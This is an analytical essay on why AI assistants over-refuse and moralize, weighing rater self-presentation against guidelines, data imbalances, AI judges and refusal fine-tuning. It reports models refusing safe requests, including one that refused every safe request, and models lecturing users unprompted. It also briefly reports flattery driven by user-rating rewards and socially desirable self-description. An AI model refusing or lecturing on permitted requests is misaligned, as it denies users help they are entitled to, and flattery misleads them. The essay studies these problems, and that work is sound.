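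Participants' motives had a modest effect on how they rated refusals. Adding up the published regression coefficients gives an estimate for each combination of motive and reply. When participants had a harmless motive, a direct refusal scored about 3 points lower than a full answer on appropriateness and 3.9 lower on satisfaction. With a harmful motive, the differences were about 1.7 and 3. Participants with a harmful motive therefore found the refusal more defensible, but still preferred the full answer on both measures. Zheng and colleagues write that participants with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones. That is true of some individual coefficients, but the totals for direct refusals give the opposite result.

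The researchers deliberately chose questions that look innocent, and they screened the replies for harmful content. One question was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the harmful motive paired with it was to write a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. Someone can sincerely believe that chatbots should not help spread false information and also think it silly to refuse that question, so it would be a mistake to call these participants hypocrites.

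At the end, participants chose which broad kinds of content chatbots should refuse, such as false information or privacy violations. Zheng and colleagues report these choices separately from the ratings and do not test whether people who wanted chatbots to refuse a category were less annoyed by refusals in that category. Such a test would more directly measure the gap between what people think chatbots should refuse and how they react when refused. The participants were also role-playing and had no real need for the chatbot's answers.

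Zheng and colleagues then gave the same kinds of reply to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals, the opposite of what participants preferred. When the prompt stated a harmful motive, several ranked direct refusal first. Two, however, ranked a full answer first even for requests that looked harmful.

A mismatch like this is expected if the labels came from people who had no use for the answers. But reward models can also learn from AI judges' labels, and the mismatch is not evidence of why any human rater preferred a refusal.

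### Judging for a stranger and asking for oneself

Third parties and users disagree about conversations even when nobody has a reputation to protect. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared users' and third parties' ratings of chatbots designed to be empathetic, and found that the third parties' ratings did not reflect the users' experience. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) found that users preferred chatbots whose style they felt was similar to their own. Third parties' ratings of that similarity were only weakly related to users' preferences, and not significantly related to users' own ratings of it. A difference between third parties' and users' ratings is therefore not in itself a sign of self-presentation.

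Self-presentation would still lead raters to judge a lecture about Acme shares differently when they asked the question themselves, because the lecture criticizes them only in that case.

Concern for a stranger could also reverse her choice. She knows her own finances and reasons for asking, but not those of everyone else who might send the same request, so she can want a careful answer for them and a blunt one for herself without contradicting herself. The doctors' advice on cancer treatment was ambiguous in the same way.

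A rough calculation suggests that self-presentation is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Pasch's voters and Anthropic's paid raters. When the voters had made illicit requests, ethical refusals won 15% of comparisons and lost 34%, so they won 31% of those with a winner. The paid raters chose refusals of violent or illegal requests roughly 57% of the time. Going from 31% to 57% takes a shift of about 1.1 inside σ, which is four times the shift in the anonymous punishment experiment and well above the 0.7 assumed for the Acme raters. The estimate is only indicative because the two groups saw different requests and different models, but the voters' own interest in getting an answer could account for much of the shift.

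## What developers report about their instructions to raters

Paid raters work from a client's instructions and visitors to a voting site do not, which may partly explain why their choices differ. Developers are well placed to judge this because they wrote the instructions and examined the labels. Several of their papers explain how a model became too cautious, but these explanations lack a control group that could rule out other causes.

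### Anthropic's evasive assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected labels for an early assistant. Raters wrote messages to the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one in training.

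The researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's trained assistant often met sensitive topics with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper attributes this to the raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It says they probably did so because Anthropic had simply asked them for the more harmless reply. By that standard, "I can't answer that" beats or ties with any reply that engages with the request, because it harms nobody. A footnote adds that asking raters to choose the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

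The footnote's wording matches the earlier paper's and makes self-presentation an unlikely cause of the evasion. A rater asked to pick the worse reply doesn't look cautious by clicking on it. A rater too squeamish to click on it would have made the assistant less cautious, because her label would have counted the worse reply as the better one. Looking responsible could have mattered more if some raters were choosing the more harmless reply, as the main text of *Constitutional AI* describes.

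Anthropic's raters also had more contact with their client than most. The company invited its preferred raters to a Slack channel and corresponded with them by email. It had picked them for the quality of their writing and did not filter people by how they labelled, so they had less reason than most raters to fear losing work over an unusual choice. If a wish to impress the client led raters to favor hedging, these raters should have favored it, but they marked down hedging and deflection in the labels published as HH-RLHF.

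The reward models trained on these labels did not favour modest answers in general either. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, they scored a fluent answer containing errors much higher than one that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. Evasive answers apparently scored better only when the request was hostile.

### Asking for explanations instead

Anthropic wanted its next assistant to engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. The company therefore told raters comparing the new models to prefer the more thoughtful and open reply over the more evasive one when both were equally harmless.

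That instruction could easily reward lectures. In one example from *Constitutional AI*, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The approved reply calls this an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. A short explanation like that is reasonable, but the instruction, as the paper describes it, set no limit on how much to object. A rater comparing one sentence of explanation with a paragraph of reproach could decide that the paragraph explained the harm more fully. If she also wanted to look responsible, she could choose the paragraph and still be following the instruction.

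However, the instruction cannot have directly taught Anthropic's assistants to lecture, because it applied only to tests comparing finished models, and the human labels used in training dated from before the change. It may have had an indirect effect, since a company that scores its models this way will tend to keep the ones that explain their objections. The new assistant's harmlessness labels came from an AI judge rather than from people, but the assistant too became harsh with users when it was trained too much.

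The tests give some idea of whether raters followed the new instruction. In the earlier paper, the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless scored much higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. Under the new instruction, the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues believe it shrank because raters were now penalizing evasion. But the underlying language models had also improved, and the raters had changed from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, the company whose later safety guidelines Futurism described.

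A comparison within the new tests avoids some of these problems. The helpful and harmless assistant scored worse on harmlessness later in its training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become more evasive. If they are right, raters with the new instruction penalized the evasiveness that earlier labels had encouraged. That would show that instructions matter, but it would be weak evidence about why the earlier raters chose as they did, since almost anyone will follow a direct instruction from a client.

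### Telling raters to reward humility

OpenAI had a similar problem with hedging. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on the judgments of about 40 contractors. It sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no one answer and listing several, even when one was fairly clear from the context. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to favour them too.

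This is the simplest form of the guideline explanation, and it is plausible. Checking whether an answer's doubts are justified takes time and knowledge, but anyone can spot the words "there is no one answer". A conscientious rater in a hurry could therefore reward an answer for sounding humble without wanting to look humble herself.

But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on labels collected without the instruction. The nearest comparison is with Anthropic's raters, who were told that lying isn't helpful but otherwise used their own judgment, and who marked hedging down. The two groups judged different models, so the instruction may not explain why their ratings differed. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 models sounded more certain after training with human feedback, which is some evidence against a general shift toward hedging. InstructGPT's tendency to list several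 answers may have been a specific fault rather than a general lack of confidence.

OpenAI also chose its raters partly for caution. Its screening test measured how sensitive applicants were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they identified potentially harmful answers. People who passed may have been sincerely careful, or may have learned from the test what OpenAI valued. A second group of raters, who had not taken the test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so screening made little difference to that overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues do not report whether the two groups differed on hedging.

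### When the guidelines leave a gap

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), undesired behaviour can arise when instructions to raters are "underspecified". The model may then refuse innocent requests, hedge excessively, or give advice on committing crimes.

The second kind of failure, excessive permissiveness, fits poorly with the self-presentation claim. If raters generally filled gaps in the guidelines by choosing whatever made them look responsible, those gaps should make models too cautious and rarely too permissive. The report lists both kinds of failure but not how common each was, so raters may have leaned toward caution on some subjects and missed problems on others.

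Mu, Helyar and colleagues come closer to describing a motive in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They write that raters with underspecified instructions may have to rely on "personal biases", and that the resulting model may be overly cautious or judgmental. In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

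A rater might have chosen a hotline number to look responsible, since it visibly shows concern and nobody is likely to criticize her for preferring it. But she may also have sincerely wanted the user to get help and forgotten that the user could be abroad. Mu and colleagues do not say which raters made this choice or why.

"Personal biases" could also cover several other things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that raters may endorse answers that match their own beliefs and worldviews, and that tired or careless raters may default to treating longer answers as better. Moralizing usually makes an answer longer, so fatigue alone could lead raters to favor answers that moralize.

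The guideline explanation and the self-presentation explanation can therefore both be true. In the invented Acme example, raters privately find the lecture slightly worse than the plain answer (−0.4), their wish to look responsible adds 0.7, and the guidelines add nothing. Suppose a written rule about lectures adds or subtracts one point. The table shows how often raters would then choose the lecture, and how often the assistant would lecture after the same idealized training as before (β = 0.1, with lectures in 10% of replies at the start).

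| What the guidelines ask for | Raters choose the lecture, without the wish to look responsible | With the wish | Assistant lectures, without the wish | With the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about lectures | 40% | 57% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Mark lectures down | 20% | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Favour extra caution | 65% | 79% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Raters' wish to look responsible shifts their choices in every row, but it affects the assistant much more when the guidelines don't mention lectures. In that case, either a rule against lectures or raters who didn't care how they looked would have prevented the problem, so the missing rule and the raters' motive are both causes.

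A rule against lectures also shows raters what their reviewer admires. A rater who wants to impress that reviewer would then have a reason to reject a response that lectures, but one who mainly wants to think well of herself might not. The table does not include this effect, since it is based on raters' other motives staying the same under a new rule.

### A model that refused every safe request

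Mu and colleagues also report a case in which gaps in the instructions caused extreme caution without any bias in raters' preferences. The raters had done similar safety labeling for several months and had detailed guidelines. For each request, they collected four replies from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. If the request called for a refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model could not comply earned a 7, a wordy or otherwise flawed refusal earned less, and a reply with forbidden content earned a 1. Flaws included judgmental language, defined as criticism of the user's request or values.

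The first model trained on these labels refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though the safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues traced the refusals to the mix of examples. Raters had to collect varied replies, but nobody had told them how many safe requests should include a refusal to mark as bad, and only a third did. The data therefore contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad, and the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers.

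Raters only had to see too few unnecessary refusals for this to happen, even if they didn't like them. An analyst who looked only at the finished model could easily have concluded that its raters were timid or anxious to look responsible.

OpenAI repaired the data by adding examples that labeled refusals of safe requests as bad replies, then trained a second model. The company compared this second model with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained with rule-based rewards. In the rule-based method, an AI grader checks each reply for simple features, such as an apology or judgmental language, and adds the result to the reward during training.

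| Source of safety training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| Raters with detailed guidelines | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| AI grader with written rules | 97% | 97% | 77% |

Researchers produced the first two columns without knowing which model had written each reply. The last column comes from an automated check on smaller versions of the models.

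Even after the repair, the model trained on raters' labels refused about 15% of safe requests. But when it was supposed to refuse, it used the ideal style more often than either of the other models. That style excludes judgmental language, so these raters' labels did not produce a moralizing model once the guidelines specified what to avoid. An older set of safety labels, which OpenAI considered outdated, produced a model with none of its refusals in the ideal style. This difference is partly due to the check, which used the new standard that the older raters had not worked to.

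Raters for the helpfulness-only model judged replies only by how helpful they were, and their data contained no unsafe requests. Reinforcement learning on their preferences still made the model less likely to produce forbidden content. Mu and colleagues guess that the data encouraged politeness and that this carried over into safer behaviour. Some caution may therefore come from raters who never judged a risky request.

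### Lectures that outlast refusals

OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes an early version of the same rule-based method. GPT-4 itself sorted replies to safety-related requests into categories, and OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. An example rubric in the report has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive or rambling one), a reply with forbidden content, and a safe answer.

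None of these categories separates a plain answer from an answer with a lecture attached. In an example that OpenAI's report presents as a success, an early GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes and warned about the dangers of smoking. The later version listed four places to look, but it began by declining to endorse smoking and ended by telling the user that quitting was the best option. The change did reduce refusals, but the user still got two pieces of advice they hadn't asked for.

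A reward for answering could not have removed that advice, whatever the raters' motives. This may help explain why refusals became less common before lectures did, though a single pair of replies is not enough evidence to establish this.

OpenAI also used a different instruction when it measured how much people liked GPT-4. It asked raters to judge which answer the user would have wanted for each of 5,214 real requests, and they preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. Judging from the user's point of view should make raters less likely to choose an answer because it looks responsible. But OpenAI had first removed sensitive requests, including those involving sexual content and hate speech, so the results do not cover the subjects on which raters are most likely to favour a moralizing answer.

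### Rules against preaching

By 2025, some guidelines addressed lecturing directly. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (July 2025) describes leaked documents for contractors working on Google and Meta projects. Five sets of documents included rules about preachy tone. The word "preach" appeared 123 times in the documents for one Google project, Mint.

Mint's guidelines defined a preachy reply as one that urges users to change their view, assumes bad intent, judges them or promotes an opinion they didn't ask for. Contractors gave very preachy replies the lowest score. The guidelines also listed suspect phrases, including "It is important to remember" and "I urge you to".

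In one example, a user asks whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich. Under the guidelines, raters should mark down the reply that this is "not an appropriate comparison". A rater without such a rule might well have approved of that reply as the respectable choice, because it shows respect for homeless people and the question sounds flippant.

The rule suggests that Google had found preachiness in its models' replies, but it does not show that earlier raters had rewarded it. In the Community Alignment data, raters marked down irrelevant ethical commentary without being told to. Google may have needed the rule because the preachiness came from another part of training, or because raters who disliked a lecture still chose the answer containing it when the rest was better.

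It is also unclear how much such scores change a model. Google told the Guardian that its quality raters' ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Google was responding to a story about workers at a different contractor from the one that ran Mint. Business Insider reports that some contractors also rewrote preachy replies, which would make more sense if the companies used the rewrites for training.

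By May 2025, Anthropic had almost reversed its 2022 advice that an assistant should always explain its refusals, apparently because it had found that explanations are hard to separate from lectures. Business Insider reported on that month's update to the system prompt for its assistant Claude, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. Under the updated prompt, Claude was to assume that users were acting legally and in good faith. If it would not help, it was not supposed to explain why, because that "comes across as preachy and annoying".

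In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the model could not comply. Refusals "should never be preachy", according to the text quoted in *SpecEval*. The Model Spec made exceptions for risky situations, where a short refusal could be the wrong response.

Labels may not follow a written rule, even when the rater has no reputation to protect. In an experiment reported in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, an open model from Google, chose between answers using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded it. The researchers also fitted a version that could not reward behaviour they had listed as undesirable. Rules against preaching might need similar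 enforcement, whether the labels come from people or from an AI judge.

### Whether behaviour changed after the instructions did

OpenAI's models of early 2025 mostly followed the rule on refusals. *SpecEval* tested 16 models on the Model Spec and found that most did poorly on refusal style, while OpenAI's GPT models did well. On one prompt, all three AI judges approved of GPT-4.1's short refusal and rejected the refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude models did better than OpenAI's on the Model Spec as a whole, but many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental.

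This pattern fits the view that instructions shape behaviour. OpenAI asked for short, neutral refusals and got them, while Anthropic's models still explained themselves at length. Later tests by Li and colleagues fit this view less well. Far more of GPT-5's refusals than GPT-4o's presented the user's request as wrong, even though OpenAI had published its rule against preachy refusals before it released GPT-5. The tests used harmful prompts, for which some explanation may be appropriate, but the rule was still not enough to keep refusals neutral.

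Refusals showed a different trend. Dai and colleagues built a system that checks every two weeks which topics models refuse to discuss. It asks each model to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to religion, so a refusal is probably a reaction to the subject. In the summer of 2025, models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

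GPT-5 therefore seems to have refused less often than its predecessors while judging users more often when it did refuse. The two studies used very different requests, but together they suggest that a company can change how often a model refuses without making its refusals less moralizing. A single change in raters' instructions, or in how much raters cared about looking responsible, would not easily explain both trends.

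Some changes in refusals happened too quickly for new rater labels to be the obvious cause. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related passages rise substantially in August 2025, months after the model's release. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues say the political events might explain the changes, but that this needs further investigation. They also note that companies can place automated filters around a model, which would let them change what users see without retraining anything.

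System prompts also make the evidence harder to interpret. If Anthropic tells Claude at the start of each conversation not to explain its refusals, users will see fewer lectures even if the reward model still scores lectures highly. A fall in lectures after 2025 could therefore be due to the system prompt and have nothing to do with raters.

OpenAI said that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering partly because the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *SpecEval* notes that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, but the new reward overrode that guidance. The same kind of reward would probably reduce refusals and lectures, since users dislike both. A company that introduced it at about the same time as new guidelines for raters could easily overestimate the guidelines' effect.

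Companies also had political and commercial reasons to change course. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would prioritize "intellectual freedom", and in July the US government said it would buy only language models that it considered truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Business Insider's sources say companies fear losing users to less preachy competitors. Such pressures can lead companies to simultaneously change their guidelines, system prompts, filters and choice of which model to release. No developer appears to have published a comparison of two assistants whose training differed only in the raters' instructions about caution.

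## Moralizing and over-refusal in models trained without human harmlessness labels

Some models learned to refuse and lecture even though no human had compared their answers for harm. This would show that the behaviour can arise without raters wishing to look responsible, unless raters' judgments reached the models by another route. That was possible in most of the cases below.

### Harsh answers from an AI judge's labels

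In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained an assistant at Anthropic with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model replaces human raters in judging harm. They started with 182,831 hostile prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered them, often harmfully. The researchers then had it criticize and rewrite each answer four times, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 each time. They fine-tuned a fresh language model on the rewrites.

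The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using another randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the basic version, this judge had been trained only on ordinary text, not on raters' choices. The reward model learned from the judge's 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

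The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. When it was trained for too long, however, its replies to harmful prompts could become too harsh, or most of them could include stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and called racism deeply unjust, then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were valued exactly as they were.

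Bai and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize for it too hard. Responses with a kind sentence probably scored slightly higher, so the assistant added one whether or not the user needed comforting.

Newer models sometimes express concern just as mechanically. Li and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 3.7 refusing to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then encouraging the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. They argue that such concern can itself be judgmental, because it implies that the user is ill.

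Two changes reduced the problem in Anthropic's assistant. Rewording some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers seemed to improve its behaviour. Bai and colleagues also got better results by keeping every label between 40% and 60% in a version where the judge reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. Without this limit, the labels were usually close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Under the usual formula, a 99% label trains the reward model to score the preferred answer 4.6 points above the other, while a 60% label trains it towards a gap of only 0.4.

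Neither change had anything to do with a rater's motives. But Bai and colleagues judged the improvements by reading samples, and they do not report how often the assistant was harsh before or after the changes. Their results show that an AI judge's labels can produce this behaviour, but not how much of it they produce.

### The human influence that remained

People still influenced this assistant, most obviously by writing the principles. Asking a judge which answer a wise and ethical person would give is close to asking which answer makes its author look good, so the judge will favour respectable answers even though it has no reputation of its own. The people who wrote the principles may also have wanted to look responsible, since Anthropic published the list under its own name. Bai and colleagues say only that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way for research.

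The instructions for criticizing answers also encouraged fault-finding. One was to identify ways in which the model's last answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", which implied that it was at least one of these. The researchers found that the resulting criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

Human raters made the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so self-presentation could have affected those. It is unlikely to have caused the harshness, because helpfulness labels had the opposite effect. An assistant trained on them alone became less harmless as training continued, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests such as making anthrax. Mu and colleagues suggested that such labels also encourage politeness, but politeness would not make an assistant accusatory.

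The remaining influence is the text the models were first trained on. People wrote most of it, often for readers whose opinion they cared about. The training data in Anthropic's experiment therefore still contained human self-presentation, even though no human raters judged harm.

### Learning to refuse from examples

A developer can also teach refusal without comparisons, by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how many such examples a model needs. The researchers added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained several small open models on the mixtures. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models' answers much less harmful, with no measurable loss of general ability.

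More safety examples also led to more refusals of safe requests. The researchers measured this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some use words with two meanings ("shoot a photo") or figures of speech ("kill time"), or name an acceptable target ("kill weeds in my garden"). Others ask about nonsensical discrimination, such as why black olives are weaker than men. With 2,000 safety examples, the main model gave overcautious answers to more than half of the prompts.

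The same source supplied the refusals at every step, so a change in anyone's motives cannot explain the increase. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the training data had too few harmless requests that looked harmful. A similar imbalance made OpenAI's model refuse every safe request, but here the developer had no preference labels to misread.

The models' responses also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to comply when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide, though a model that had learned why burglary is wrong should have treated both the same way.

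However, raters may have influenced the examples indirectly. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained partly on human feedback, wrote the refusals. Its refusals included moral advice. When someone asked for the worst insult, for example, it replied that it was "always better to be kind and respectful". Bianchi and colleagues reviewed the refusals by hand and kept this kind of language. If raters had taught GPT-3.5-turbo to moralize, the new models could have learned to do the same from its refusals.

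A model can also learn to give evasive answers by imitating example text, even if it never learns which answers raters preferred. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7b-chat, an open model whose training data included Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, often responded to harmful requests by saying that it did not understand the question rather than by refusing. That reply is common in HH-RLHF.

### How benchmarks count over-refusal

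The full XSTest has only 250 prompts, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of them properly. They built a larger test by having a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. One of the harmless requests is for instructions on making a realistic-looking prop knife for a play.

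Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. They flagged some requests because of a single alarming word, so Cui and colleagues had a model with no safety moderation answer the flagged requests, and restored those whose answers were harmless. This left 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They also made a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. They estimate, from a comparison with expert judgments, that fewer than 2% of the prompts are harmful.

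Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of safe prompts and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 49%. Later models from most developers refused less often.

A correlation this strong would be expected if refusal training generalizes too far. But raters who rewarded every kind of caution would also raise both refusal rates, so the correlation is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

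These tests are even less informative about moralizing, because a model could improve on all three benchmarks while lecturing as much as before. On the 80,000 prompts, Cui and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. A bare apology and a long sermon would therefore both count as refusals, while an answer with a sermon attached would usually count as help. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones, but a partial refusal is still different from a lecture.

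### Whether refusal training teaches lectures

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came closer to separating refusals from lectures. They took 256 of Bianchi's safety examples and split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They trained base models on different versions of these examples, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. An AI judge counted how many requests each model answered, excluding partial refusals and overly cautious replies.

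| Safety examples contained | Safe XSTest requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe XSTest requests answered, Mistral 7B | Malicious requests answered, Llama | Malicious requests answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
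| Reasons only, naming the act requested | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Models trained only on the stock phrase refused many safe requests, even though their safety examples had no moral content. Models trained only on reasons answered far more of these requests, but also helped with malicious requests slightly more often. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase leads models to react to superficial features of a request, such as an alarming verb. Putting the phrase last caused fewer false refusals than putting it first.

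In a sample reply to a user who asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on phrases and reasons apologized, said it could not help with anything potentially harmful, and added that it was important to use caution when handling balloons. It lectured the user about a harmless request, although no rater had chosen that reply. The model trained only on reasons said blowing up a balloon was fun and easy, and gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, however, it warned that this was illegal and dangerous and that it was important to follow the law.

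Refusal training can therefore teach a model to lecture if the examples contain lectures, and the model can then lecture users when it wrongly refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim did not count lectures separately, so it is unclear how often this happened. Their examples originally came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so raters may have influenced the wording of the lectures, but that would not explain why moving a stock phrase changed the number of refusals.

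Rewards that measure only harmful content give a model no reason to lecture. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used OpenAI's automatic moderation tool to score answers to harmful prompts:

reward = 1 − the answer's highest harmfulness score

"I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" scores close to 1, so adding a paragraph of reproach could hardly raise the reward. If this were the only reward in training, a model could earn nearly the full reward by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar therefore also included harmless prompts and rewarded helpful answers to them.

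Kim and Kumar were mainly concerned with models that reason before they answer. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely considered a harmful course of action in their reasoning. When a model did, its final answer tended to be more harmful. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning often just confirms a refusal the model was already going to give, so it doesn't help the model tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

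Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. When they applied the sum of the reasoning and answer rewards to the whole reply, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately worked better, and the resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the open models of similar size they compared it with. Over-refusal therefore depends partly on which part of a reply each reward applies to, and raters don't make that choice.

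Released models also sometimes refuse without lecturing. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, and the 70-billion-parameter version gave none in 68%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Li and colleagues suggest that the bare refusals may reflect cruder safety training. Training a model to refuse does not necessarily make it moralize, so an explanation of over-refusal may not explain the lectures.

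### AI judges and ethical refusals

AI judges have no job or reputation to protect, so their preferences offer another test of the self-presentation explanation. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same LMArena comparisons that visitors had voted on. The judges saw the request and both answers, but not the models' names, and could declare a tie.

| | LMArena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
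|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals that lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical refusals that won, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals that won, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Change in win rate for ethical refusals, with controls (points) | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Change in win rate for technical refusals, with controls (points) | −20 | −20 | −29 |

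The judges declared fewer ties than voters did, which raised the win rates of all kinds of answers. Excluding ties removes that effect, but the judges still favored ethical refusals much more than voters did. They differed little from voters on technical refusals, so a general preference for refusals doesn't explain the gap. With ties excluded, the judges ranked ethical refusals above technical ones, while voters ranked them below.

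GPT-4o differs from the voters by a shift of about 1.4 inside σ, and Llama differs from them by about 1.1. The rough comparison of LMArena voters with Anthropic's paid raters also gave about 1.1. A judge with no reputation at stake can therefore differ from users as much as paid raters seem to, so the paid raters' preference for refusals is weaker evidence that they wanted to look responsible.

Even so, ethical refusals lost more comparisons than they won with both AI judges. Training on these judges' labels would probably make such refusals less common overall, though not on requests where the judges preferred them.

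Ethical disclaimers attached to an answer showed no such gap. With controls, they lowered the win rate by about 6 points with voters, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama, so AI judges did not generally reward these disclaimers. Stronger evidence that judges favour moralizing comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that one judge preferred refusals that criticized the user.

Pasch suggests that the judges reward ethical refusals because they were trained to treat refusing as responsible, but the comparison does not test this. Both judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were trained partly on human preference labels. If the raters wanted to look responsible when they gave those labels, the judges' preference for ethical refusals could come from those raters.

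### Models that give the respectable answer

Language models also describe themselves in socially desirable ways. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Aadesh Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt describe giving models a standard personality questionnaire. After about five questions in a row, the models began to describe themselves as more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares the shift to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extroversion.

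The shift appeared from the start when the researchers told a model that it was taking a personality test. Rewording the questions made no difference, so the models were probably not just recalling familiar items. Reversing the scale, so that higher scores were worse, only partly reduced the effect. According to *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), the models that shifted included GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2.

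In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer a questionnaire as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. They calculated the size of the bias by dividing the average change in a trait score by how much that change varied between the invented people.

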